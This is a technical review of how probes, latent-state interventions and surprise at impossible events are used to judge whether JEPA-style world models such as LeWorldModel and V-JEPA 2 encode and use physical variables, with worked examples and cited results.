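*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) concludes from linear probes that its latent space is "not merely predictive but physically grounded". Going from a high probe score to that conclusion involves several distinct claims: that the latent contains the probed quantity, encodes it linearly and gives it a coordinate of its own, that the predictor uses it, and that the readout would still be right outside the data.

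Probes are best at showing whether a quantity is present in the latent, and the result can be clearly negative. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) used nonlinear probes to test for the mass, drag and stiffness of simulated objects at moments of contact. For three of the six models compared, $R^2$ was within 0.01 of zero on all three properties, while the best of the others reached 0.50 on stiffness.

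A successful probe shows only that the latent predicts the quantity in data like the test data. For example, if a lamp casts a ball's shadow and never moves during recording, a probe can recover the ball's position perfectly from an encoder that tracks only the shadow.

A successful linear probe also shows that the latent encodes the quantity linearly over the range tested. Failure is harder to interpret, particularly for angles. Suppose a latent stored the sine and cosine of an angle exactly, and every angle from −180 to 180 degrees was equally likely. The best linear probe for the angle in degrees would have an $r$ of only 0.78, because the number jumps from 180 to −180 while the latent moves smoothly round a circle. A linear probe for the sine and cosine would be perfect. Some of the gap between the linear and nonlinear scores for Push-T's block angle may come from using the angle itself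 as the target.

An ordinary probe score cannot show whether a quantity has its own coordinate. Suppose the latent stores the positions of the ball and the lamp rotated by 45 degrees, as $u = (B + L)/\sqrt 2$ and $v = (B - L)/\sqrt 2$, where $B$ and $L$ are independent and each has variance 1. A linear probe recovers both positions exactly, with an $R^2$ of 1, because $B = (u + v)/\sqrt 2$ and $L = (u - v)/\sqrt 2$. But the correlation of $u$ with both $B$ and $L$ is $1/\sqrt 2$, or about 0.71. The same is true of $v$, except that its correlation with $L$ is negative. Either coordinate alone therefore explains half the variance of each position, and a change in it does not show which object moved. The JEPA losses that favour a round Gaussian are unchanged by such a rotation, so there is no reason to expect training to avoid it.

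The probe for $B$ puts equal weight on $u$ and $v$, so its weights reveal the mixing, but $R^2$ does not. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) does reflect the mixing because it compares single coordinates with single variables, and the rotated latent has an MCC of only 0.71.

Liu and colleagues measured both scores on four visual control tasks: Two-Room, OGBench, Reacher and Push-T. All the models they compared kept substantial information about the state, as measured by a nonlinear decoder from latent to state. The contrast between the two scores was sharpest on OGBench, where PLDM had an $R^2$ of 0.989 but an MCC of only 0.485. For comparison, under the rank correlations they used, a latent that mixed four independent Gaussian variables in equal parts would have an MCC of about 0.48.

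Mixing may not be the whole explanation. A latent that stored an angle as a sine and a cosine would also have a lower MCC, because neither coordinate rises steadily with the angle. The 0.989 also depends on which variables were probed. When Maes and colleagues probed PLDM on OGBench-Cube for variables that included yaw and joint velocity, the overall nonlinear correlation was only 0.60, so Liu and colleagues presumably scored an easier set. Even so, the example shows that being able to read the state from a latent doesn't imply that the latent stores the variables in separate coordinates.

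### Whether the predictor uses what the probe finds

A probe is a new model that learns its own way to read a quantity from the latent, and the predictor may read that quantity differently or not use it. In Two-Room, for example, Maes and colleagues found that a linear probe recovered the agent's position equally well from the latents of LeWorldModel and PLDM ($r$ = 0.996 for both), although PLDM planned better. DINO-WM also planned better than LeWorldModel, with a linear $r$ of only 0.824. The researchers concluded that the cause of LeWorldModel's weaker planning must lie in the dynamics model or the planning procedure.

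Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, located the bottleneck in the planning procedure. On a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a linear probe recovered held-out positions in Two-Room with an $R^2$ of 0.992. The planner, however, has no probe and instead estimates the agent's distance from its goal using the squared distance between latents, which had a correlation of only 0.43 with the true distance. The latent distance rose with the true distance over short separations, levelled off at about 80 units and fell slightly beyond 120, so the planner could score a move away from a distant goal as progress. The weights that Maes and colleagues released gave similar results, with a probe $R^2$ of 0.963 and a correlation of 0.39.

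Both findings can be true because position depends on only two of the latent's 192 directions, while the distance between latents adds up differences along all of them. Singh then had the planner instead compare positions that the probe decoded from the predicted latents. Success on distant goals rose from 26% to 88% with no retraining, so the predictor had already been tracking position accurately enough for planning. Singh tested only one very simple environment and one training run per model, so it is unclear how often this happens elsewhere.

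Probe scores also fail to rank models that have all learned something. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four variants of LeWorldModel on Push-T whose linear probes for the state all have an $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90. The variants' success rates range from 49% to 93%. A fifth variant, trained without SIGReg, had an $R^2$ of −6.14 and succeeded 2% of the time. In *LeWAM*'s experiments, the probes' $R^2$ on Push-T also fell, to zero, when LeWorldModel was trained without SIGReg. So probes reliably detect collapse but may be of little further use once a model has avoided it.

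Probes for actions have the same limitation. In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026), extra training made actions easier to recover from two successive latents, raising the $R^2$ from 0.25 to 0.80. But models trained with two versions of this method scored similarly on a probe of the change between latents, so those scores could not explain why one planned better than the other.

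Probing predicted latents, as Singh did and as decoding the rollouts does informally, at least shows that the predictor preserves a quantity. To show that the forecast depends on that quantity, one has to edit the latent along the probe's direction and see whether the forecast changes.

### Controls

A high probe score means little without a baseline. An encoder with random weights still gives different latents to a dot on the left and a dot on the right, so a probe may recover the dot's position from a network that has learned nothing. A probe can sometimes recover it from raw pixels too. The evidence in the encoder's favour is how far its score exceeds these baselines.

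A probe's margin over the raw input can be much smaller than its score. In the simulated worlds of Klindt and colleagues, a linear readout of the raw observations already explained between 73% and 78% of the variance of the true state. Training with SIGReg raised that to more than 99.9% in all but the largest world, but an $R^2$ of 0.75 would have been no evidence that training had helped. Klindt and colleagues also took encoders trained on photographs and probed them for nine annotated properties of the pictures. Average balanced accuracy was 0.677 for LeJEPA's encoder and 0.555 for raw pixels.

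The probe tables by Maes and colleagues compare only trained models. The score for the agent's position in Push-T is 0.974, but the agent is a blue dot on a plain background, and the tables do not show how close an untrained encoder would have come to that score.

Another baseline measures how well other variables predict the same target. *Beyond Prediction Gain* (2026) trains three predictors of one target. The first receives only the current state, the second receives the state and the latent, and the third receives the state and a variable unrelated to the action. The method credits the latent only if the second predictor outperforms the other two. A similar comparison would help interpret the joint velocity results on OGBench-Cube. If the arm's true pose alone predicts the velocity with an $r$ of 0.85, DINO-WM's latent need not contain any information about motion.

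The probe can also be too powerful. With 192 inputs and 256 hidden units, a nonlinear probe of the kind described above has about 49,700 adjustable numbers, nearly one for each of its 50,000 training latents. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in work on language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have no meaning, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They called this a control task, and defined the probe's selectivity as the gap between its scores on the real task and the control task.

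For video, the random labels would have to be assigned to something that recurs in the test frames, as words recur in test sentences. For example, one could divide the floor in Push-T into small squares and give each a random number. If a nonlinear probe learned those numbers as well as it learned the block's angle, its success with the angle would show that the latent distinguishes one situation from another, but little about how the latent is organised.

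The split between training and test data also matters, because successive frames are nearly identical and a random split puts close copies of the training frames into the test set. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* avoids this by keeping each recorded trajectory entirely in one set or the other. The test trajectories are still similar in kind to the training ones.

### Held-out combinations

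A stricter test withholds particular combinations of circumstances. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear probes can fail this test even when the latent is a linear function of the true variables. The failure arises when the latent has fewer coordinates than there are variables to store, which is known as superposition. Such a latent can still store the variables if only a few of them are active at a time.

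Suppose a scene has a red, a green and a blue lamp, with brightnesses $r$, $g$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, and at most two are ever on. A latent with two coordinates stores all three as

$$(r - b,\; g - b).$$

In every recorded frame, either the red and green lamps are on or the green and blue lamps are. A probe trained to classify whether the red lamp is brighter than 0.5 learns to test whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5. That coordinate equals $r$ when red and green are on. When green and blue are on, it is zero or negative, and the correct answer is no. The probe is therefore right on every recorded frame.

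Now someone turns on red at 0.9 and blue at 0.7. The latent is $(0.2, -0.7)$, and the probe wrongly outputs a low brightness for red. The latent still determines both brightnesses. Of the three possible pairs of lamps, only red and blue can produce these two numbers, and solving for them gives $b = 0.7$ and $r = 0.9$. But this requires searching over which lamps might be on, which no single weighted sum can do.

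Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran larger versions of this test with synthetic data. With up to 500 variables, a linear probe's accuracy on held-out combinations was about 0.83. A method that searched for the few active variables behind each latent reached 0.92, or 0.97 when it was also given the true mixing matrix. With many more variables, the method could no longer learn that matrix well and was less accurate than the linear probe, so it is not yet a general replacement for the probe.

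They also estimate that, with a million possible concepts and 100 of them active at once, linear recovery takes about 20,000 coordinates, while nonlinear recovery takes about 920.

None of this evidence comes from JEPAs. The tests on real networks used language models, and they could not show the failure itself because no public dataset withholds known combinations of concepts. On Push-T, LeWorldModel has 192 coordinates for a handful of variables, so superposition seems unnecessary. It is more likely in an encoder for internet video, which contains thousands of kinds of object. Even without superposition, probes need to be tested on new combinations, because a probe can also learn a shortcut from any two things that always occur together.

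### Prediction, reconstruction and actions

Probes have also been used in the debate over whether to predict latents or pixels. Wang and colleagues write that a probing study shows that the prediction objective, not reconstruction, makes the latents of video models informative about actions. The study, *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (Yeom, Kim and colleagues, 2026), is subtitled "Prediction over Reconstruction", but its revised text supports a weaker claim.

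Yeom and colleagues probed ten kinds of network on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. They trained a nonlinear probe on 10 tasks to recover the robot's action, seven numbers for movement, rotation and grip, and tested it on four others. V-JEPA 2, with its encoder frozen, had an $R^2$ of 0.40. Two networks trained to compress and reconstruct still images scored below zero, but VideoMAE, which learns from video by reconstructing hidden patches in pixels, scored 0.46. Training on video therefore looks at least as important as predicting latents. The networks also differ in so many other ways that Yeom and colleagues decline to attribute the results to the training objective.

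They then ran a better-controlled comparison, training the same networks further with different objectives and probing them again:

| Further training | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAE |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 0.455 | 0.513 |
| Recover the action from two frames | 0.863 | 0.829 |
| The same, with actions shuffled within each task | 0.184 | 0.422 |
| Predict the next features from the current ones and the action | 0.326 | 0.454 |

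Learning to recover the action made it much more readable, and the shuffled control shows that this depended on pairing each action with its true effect. Predicting the next features, as an action-conditioned JEPA does, made the action slightly less readable in both networks. This weakens the idea that prediction alone produces latents rich in information about actions, but it does not count against JEPAs as world models. The predictor already receives the action as an input, so storing it in the encoder's features would do little to improve the prediction. Yeom and colleagues suggest the same explanation for a separate comparison, in which a pixel-generating model's probe score fell from 0.26 to −0.32 when the network received the actions during training.

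The choice of test tasks mattered even more. When Yeom and colleagues tested the frozen encoders on all 26 held-out tasks instead of four, V-JEPA 2's score fell from 0.449 to −0.006, no better than a constant guess, and VideoMAE's fell from 0.472 to −0.186. The benefit of correctly paired actions over shuffled ones held across all 26. Absolute probe scores from a few tasks are evidently a poor guide to other tasks, and differences between matched models are more reliable.

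### A necessary condition

Defenders of probing accept much of this. Klindt and colleagues describe linear identifiability as a "necessary, albeit not sufficient" condition for faithful linear probing, citing *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, which Klindt co-wrote, for the "not sufficient" part. They argue that if the latent is a rotation of the true state, a linear probe must succeed. A linear probe that fails on a true variable therefore refutes the claim that the model has recovered the state. The test takes little effort and doesn't require understanding the network. It is worth running because models do fail it, as LeWorldModel does on the yaw of the robot's hand.

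Linear readability is necessary for a world model in their sense, but not in every sense. For example, suppose the encoder stores the cube of a ball's position. If the position has a standard Gaussian distribution, a linear probe for it has an $R^2$ of only 0.60, yet the predictor can still predict the effect of every push exactly. A low linear score is therefore not evidence that the model mispredicts the effects of actions.

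A failed nonlinear probe is more serious, as long as the same probe succeeds on another encoder's latents for the same frames. This is the case for the yaw of the robot's hand, which the probe recovers from DINO-WM's latents but not from LeWorldModel's. If LeWorldModel gives nearly the same latent to the hand at different yaw angles, no predictor working from that latent alone can predict how the fingers will meet the cube.

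## Intervening on the latent state

To test whether a JEPA's predictor uses the information a probe decodes from the latent state, researchers shift that state along the probe's direction for some variable. They then run the rest of the network on the edited state and check whether the output changes as it would if the variable really had a different value.

The usual edit is $h' = h + \alpha w$, where $h$ is the latent, $w$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. Suppose one unit along $w$ raises a probe's reading of the ball's position by 5 centimetres. To raise the reading by 10 centimetres, a researcher sets $\alpha$ to 2. A predictor that relies on this direction should then forecast the ball 10 centimetres further along and, under a fixed lamp, its shadow 20 centimetres further along.

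An edit of this kind tests what causes what inside the network, not whether the network has the causes in the environment right. If the encoder tracks only the ball's shadow, an edit still shifts the forecast for the ball by the right amount under a fixed lamp, because the predictor uses the edited number. But the forecast goes wrong when someone moves the lamp.

### What a clean result needs

Almost any large change to a latent will change the output, so the edit has to outperform random shifts of the same size. Shifts of equal length aren't always comparable, because a shift of 1 may be ordinary in one direction and far outside the data in another. The output should also change in the right way and by the right amount, while other variables stay the same, so an edit that moves the ball shouldn't move the lamp.

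Edited latents should also resemble ones the network normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common methods produce latents that don't, and that this is only sometimes harmless. It cites experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. An edit can also produce the expected output through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

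When an edit fails, the fault may lie with the probe that supplied the direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why, using the principal directions of the data, along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. A linear probe's weight on each direction is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights and $n$ is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with the ball's position. Another hardly varies, with a variance of 0.0001, and has a covariance of 0.001 by chance. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.9 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along a direction the network may ignore. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights are 0.89 and 0.10.

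In the language model Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues replaced the component of one person's latent along a probe's birth-year direction with the same component from another person's latent. The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as making no edit. Swapping along a penalised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1.

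Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, come close to meeting all these requirements, though their model is a recurrent network, not a JEPA. It has a hidden state of 192 numbers, and they trained it on noisy measurements of two colliding objects. They first gave the network an altered velocity through its normal input to check that it could forecast the consequences. They then edited the hidden state once, along only four directions, let the network run for 12 steps and compared its forecast with the simulator's.

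The velocity edit met Liu and Chen's criteria in two of three newly trained networks, and the third fell short only on trajectories without collisions. Random edits of the same length failed in all three. Edits to an object's position did not pass the controls. The training data included trajectories with altered velocities, so a network trained only on ordinary recordings might do worse. Liu and Chen scored the forecasts against the simulator, so their result is also evidence about whether the network models the environment correctly, at least for small changes in velocity.

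### Motion direction in V-JEPA 2

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, listed at ICML 2026, applies such tests to a JEPA. It used 400 synthetic clips of motion in eight directions and V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder, in the version with 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. A probe identified the direction of motion with 96% accuracy at layer 4 and 100% by layer 7, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Information about direction was spread over 57% of the dimensions.

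The study located the motion signal using sparse probes, principal components and differences between the average latents for each direction of motion. It applied three types of intervention with four matched controls. At layer 7, removing the signal from the latent (ablation) had 43 times the effect of the random-direction control. The ratio was 54 in a larger version of V-JEPA 2 and 5.3 on real videos from the Kinetics dataset.

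The large ratios are good evidence that the encoder uses what the probes found. But random directions are a weak baseline. The averages of eight classes differ along at most seven directions, and seven random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space would on average capture less than 1% of that difference. Ablation also removes information instead of changing it, so it can show that later layers depend on the motion signal, but not that replacing "left" with "up" would make them process the clip as upward motion.

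The subspaces that carried the motion signal aligned only moderately between settings, with a score of 0.35, yet 99% of the causal effect remained. The study concludes that the causal structure is more stable than its geometry. Redundancy could also explain this, since an encoder that stores the direction of motion many times over would respond similarly to edits in quite different subspaces.

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, found this sort of redundancy in V-JEPA 2 and in VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing pixels. They trained a probe for the direction of a rolling ball, removed the axis it used, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until the probes failed. In the layers where direction first became readable, this took 40 to 50 axes. Shifting the latent along one axis left the decoded direction more than 80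 degrees from the target, compared with about 90 degrees by chance. Shifting it along all the axes reduced the error to less than half a degree.

That experiment scored the direction decoded after the edit. Editing every axis that probes can read is very likely to change what a probe reads, so the result is better evidence of how the encoder stores direction than of how it uses direction. Another of their experiments, which suppressed short-range attention in the same layers, is more informative about use. This stopped the network from comparing nearby patches and moments. The $R^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy at telling possible from impossible events fell from 78% to 62%. Accuracy at classifying still images barely changed, so the damage was specific to motion.

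The two studies describe similar findings in different terms. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* calls motion a "causally functional latent variable", while Joseph and colleagues argue against compact state variables like those of a physics engine. Both can be right, because a network can use a variable without storing it compactly. Joseph and colleagues also expected a physics engine to reuse direction when judging whether an event is possible, but only 7–13% of the subspace for that judgement overlapped with the direction subspace. Both studies worked on the encoder, so neither tests whether V-JEPA 2's predictor would forecast a different path after an edit.

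### Edits to models that forecast

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, listed at the ICLR conference, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Neither is a JEPA. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete symbols and predicts the next ones, while DIAMOND generates the next frame with a diffusion model. In Breakout, a linear probe read the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND, but a probe on raw pixels failed. Probes could read the paddle's position almost perfectly from both networks, but also from raw pixels.

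Zhang then edited layer 5 of IRIS on Breakout along the probes' directions and measured success by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities moved. The divergence had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the size of the edit, and Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations.

This evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. For small edits in any direction that affects the output, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's size. If the sizes are evenly spaced from zero, the sizes and their squares already have a correlation of about 0.97. Edits in random directions might therefore have done as well, and the study did not include them as a control. The divergence also measures only how much the prediction changed, not what it changed into. An edit meant to move the ball right would score the same if the predicted ball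 moved left.

In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, orikabeli examined side effects more closely in a small experiment on LeWorldModel. orikabeli edited the encoder on ten Push-T frames and used nonlinear probes to measure how far the agent and the block appeared to move. Steering along a linear probe's direction moved the agent and left the rest of the scene largely unchanged, but no method moved the block without moving the agent nearly as much.

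orikabeli blames the training data, in which the block moves only when the agent pushes it. That correlation could cause the side effect even if the encoder stored both positions perfectly. Suppose the latents form a round Gaussian, as SIGReg encourages, and the two positions have a correlation of $\rho$ in the recordings. An edit along the block's probe direction that moves the block by one standard deviation then also moves the agent's reading by $\rho$ standard deviations. An edit designed to hold the agent's reading fixed would avoid this, so the failure doesn't prove that the two are inseparable. The experiment also left the predictor alone, and so did not test LeWorldModel's forecasts.

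### Hiding objects during training

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in terms of intervention. A frozen encoder divides each frame into slots of 128 numbers, ideally one slot per object. During training, the recent history of some slots is hidden from the predictor, leaving only the earliest frame to identify the missing object. The predictor has to fill in the hidden history as well as forecast the future. It can't succeed by continuing each object's own path, and must use clues from the other objects, such as a block that the hidden ball knocked aside. After training, the predictor receives the full history.

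The method was tested on CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened without one of the objects. Masking four of the seven slots raised accuracy on these questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. Accuracy over all questions rose from 82.8% to 89.4%. The best amount of masking depended on the encoder. With another slot encoder, masking two slots raised counterfactual accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, but masking four lowered it to 34.1%.

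Causal-JEPA extends each 128-frame video to 160 frames in latent space, and a second network, trained on CLEVRER's questions and answers, uses the extended sequence to answer the questions. The evaluation never removes an object and runs the model forward without it. The gain therefore shows that masking makes the latents more useful for answering counterfactual questions, but not that the model can simulate what would happen without the object.

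The gain on CLEVRER also does not depend on hiding whole objects. Nam and colleagues also tried hiding the same share of slot latents at scattered points or in contiguous blocks. The table gives the percentage of counterfactual questions answered correctly.

| Share hidden | Whole objects | Scattered latents | Contiguous blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 49.7 | 56.9 | 57.8 |
| 2/7 | 50.3 | 65.8 | 61.7 |
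| 3/7 | 63.6 | 51.1 | 67.2 |
| 4/7 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 69.8 |

Masking contiguous blocks worked better than masking whole objects at every level. Scattered masking did just as well at the highest level, even though it leaves neighbouring moments of the same object visible and so often lets the predictor interpolate. Preventing interpolation therefore can't be the main reason for the improvement.

Object masking had a larger effect on planning. Causal-JEPA's success rate on Push-T rose from 76.0% without masking to 88.7% with one of the four slots masked. When the same share of latents was hidden, the success rate was 84.7% if they were scattered and 55.3% if they were in blocks. DINO-WM reached 91.3%, but Causal-JEPA used an input about 1% as large and planned 50 trajectories in 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 seconds for DINO-WM.

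### From "interventions" to "masking"

*Causal-JEPA* was originally subtitled "Learning World Models through Object-Level Latent Interventions", and Nam and colleagues still use that subtitle on the model's download page. The ICML version replaces "Latent Interventions" with "Latent Masking". The abstract originally said that masking "induces latent interventions with counterfactual-like effects" and prevents shortcuts, but the revised abstract says that it imposes "structured partial observability" and discourages shortcuts. One conference listing combines the new title with the old sentence about masking.

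The revised paper keeps the name Causal-JEPA and still calls masking a latent intervention, but now describes it as an intervention on what the predictor can observe. It uses "causal" to mean predictive dependencies that run from past to future and stay stable under masking, and says it does not claim to identify causes. Kim's survey had already repeated the earlier wording, describing the model as "introducing object-level latent interventions", although it also warns that dividing a scene into objects is not the same as modelling how interventions change it.

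Hiding a slot sets the predictor's input from outside. Both the revised paper and Resani and Shi point out that it does not change anything in the scene. Suppose the ball and its shadow each have a slot, and the lamp is fixed. Training then rewards inferring the ball from its shadow as much as the shadow from the ball, although only the ball causes the shadow. Removing the ball itself would make the shadow vanish, but hiding the ball's slot leaves the shadow where it was.

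The theorem in *Causal-JEPA* fits this reading. According to it, the best predictor of a hidden object uses a smallest set of other variables that contains all the available information about the object. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that this set may include the object's effects, or variables that merely share a hidden cause with it. Masking is therefore a harder prediction task, though the planning results suggest that it can teach a network more about collisions than ordinary prediction does.

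"Counterfactual-like" is also a loose description, because masking involves no second outcome under the same disturbance. In the earlier example of a counterfactual, a push that normally moves the ball 10 centimetres moves it 12 because of a draught. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that no world model trained only on what actually happened can by itself determine where the ball would have gone without the push, because the answer depends on that particular draught. The proposed remedy starts with the observed outcome, adds the model's prediction without the push and subtracts its prediction with the push. In the example, this correctly gives $12 + (0 - 10) = 2$ centimetres. The method works when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, and it raised the $R^2$ for counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96% in four simulators.

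Resani and Shi saved the full state of the Push-T simulator, ran it forward once with an action and once with a reference action that does nothing, and trained a model to predict the difference. With the same kind of slots as Causal-JEPA, this model's error in predicting the effects of actions that moved the block was 12% lower than a masked model's. The masked model was no better than chance at distinguishing what responds to an action from what doesn't. The comparison favours Resani and Shi's model, which had the second run to learn from.

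In a fairer test, Resani and Shi fine-tuned two versions of LeWorldModel on the same pairs of runs and trained only one to predict the difference between the runs in each pair. That version's latent-space error in predicting the effects of actions was 28% lower. On new pairs not selected by outcome, the improvement shrank to 11%, and a readout of the block's physical movement was 3% less accurate when the block moved. The method also requires restoring exactly the same state and noise for both runs, which is impossible with a real robot.

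## Surprise at impossible events

Researchers can edit the video instead of the network's latent. They show the model a physically impossible event and measure its prediction error.

### Violation of expectation

Developmental psychologists devised this method, called violation of expectation, for infants, who can't answer questions. An infant watches two nearly identical scenes, one of which is impossible. In the impossible scene, a ball might roll behind a screen and never reappear. If infants look longer at that scene, they presumably expected something else. They might instead prefer how that scene looks, so experimenters usually let them get used to the display first.

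For a JEPA, surprise takes the place of looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, define the surprise at frame $t$ as

$$S_t = \lVert p(f(V_{t:t+C})) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \rVert_1.$$

The encoder $f$ receives $C$ frames of the video $V$, and the predictor $p$ predicts the latents of the next $M$ frames. A second encoder, $g$, processes the whole window and supplies the actual latents of those $M$ frames. The surprise $S_t$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual latents. The window then moves along the video, and averaging $S_t$ over all windows gives one number per clip. A model gets a pair right if its average surprise is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing scores 50%.

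In clips testing whether objects continue to exist, the average surprise for possible clips was about 0.56. Surprise was only 0.008 higher for the impossible versions of the same scenes, while it varied between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.016. Pairing matters because the effect is this small, and comparing two versions of one scene removes most of the variation between scenes. For clips judged singly, Garrido and colleagues had more success using the highest surprise in the clip than the average.

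### What V-JEPA detected

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA learned from ordinary video without actions. It scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes; 66% on GRASP, a simulated set covering more kinds of event; and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses film of real objects. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were given both clips and asked which was impossible. Gemini gave no choice in 10–15% of cases, which counted as errors.

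The table lists the properties on which a smaller V-JEPA significantly outperformed untrained networks. Accuracy is in per cent, and the V-JEPA results are averaged over five training runs.

| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Objects don't vanish or appear | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Objects follow continuous paths | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Objects keep their shape | 83.7 | 51.7 |
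| GRASP | Objects need support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Dropped objects fall | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Objects don't vanish or appear | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Objects follow continuous paths | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Objects don't change motion by themselves | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel-lab | Objects don't vanish or appear | 72.1 | 52.5 |

On GRASP, V-JEPA showed no significant gain for colour constancy, solidity (objects can't pass through each other) or collisions. It also failed on gravity and solidity in InfLevel-lab, but those failures are less informative because V-JEPA's memory of a few seconds is too short to include the earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a container has a bottom.

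These scores are close to the best the model can achieve, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that worked best for each property. Fixing that number lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) similarly reports 84.2% for V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys with a fixed context, compared with 87.2% for the best of several runs in an earlier test.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects, and that the key is predicting in a learned latent space. Their IntPhys result is hard to dismiss because the largest V-JEPA got fewer than 0.3% of pairs wrong on the private test set, which has 3,600 videos per property, even though some events are hidden behind a screen.

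### Harder scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark with realistic lighting, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of view. Each scene has four videos. In one example, a silver ball either rolls straight down a path or swerves, with or without a brick obstacle in the way. Rolling straight is impossible when the obstacle is there, and swerving is impossible when it isn't. A model that always assigned more surprise to swerving would be right only when the path is clear, and would score 50%.

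The table compares accuracy on the original IntPhys with accuracy on the main and held-out parts of IntPhys 2, in per cent.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

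The main scores are the best of about a dozen runs for most models, while the held-out scores come from a single run. V-JEPA 2's held-out score corresponds to 97 correct pairs out of 172. Random guessing would average 86 correct pairs and get at least 97 about one time in twenty. People had a harder task than the models because they rated each video on its own.

Cosmos predicts in the latent space of an autoencoder built to generate images, so Bordes and colleagues class it as a pixel predictor. It did nearly as well as V-JEPA 2 on the original IntPhys, which shows that a model can pass that test without predicting in a JEPA's latent space.

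Training on more naturalistic footage did not help either. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, and V-JEPA 2 scored 52% in the same tests. The surprise curves for the possible and impossible clips were nearly the same, so small fluctuations could determine which had the higher average.

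Even when a model's surprise score is low, its latents might contain relevant knowledge. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, trained linear probes to classify IntPhys 2 events as possible or impossible. On scenes the probes hadn't been trained on, accuracy was 57.9% for the largest V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% for VideoMAE2. V-JEPA 2's latents therefore contain some relevant information, but a linear probe can't extract much of it.

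### LeWorldModel and the teleported block

Maes and colleagues ran a simpler test on LeWorldModel in Two-Room, Push-T and OGBench-Cube. They compared an ordinary trajectory with one where an object changed colour halfway through and another where objects jumped to random positions. In Push-T, both the agent and the block jumped. The jumps raised surprise significantly in all three environments ($p < 0.01$), while the colour changes had a weaker effect that was not significant. They interpret this to mean that the model is more sensitive to physical than to visual disturbances.

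The other models tested, PLDM and DINO-WM, showed a different pattern. In Two-Room and Push-T, their surprise rose after both kinds of change. In OGBench-Cube, neither change raised DINO-WM's surprise significantly, and PLDM's increase was not consistently significant.

Maes and colleagues treat a sudden colour change as a visual disturbance, so LeWorldModel's weak response to one would count in its favour on their test. The same response would count against it on GRASP, which classes the change as a violation of physics because real objects don't change colour spontaneously.

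Low surprise can also mean that the latent doesn't encode the changed property. If an encoder gives a red block and a blue block the same latent, repainting the block can't change the surprise, whatever the predictor has learned. For example, LeWorldModel's latent hardly records the rotation of the robot's hand about its vertical axis, so a sudden spin of the hand would probably cause little surprise. For a fair test, researchers first have to check that the encoder responds to the property.

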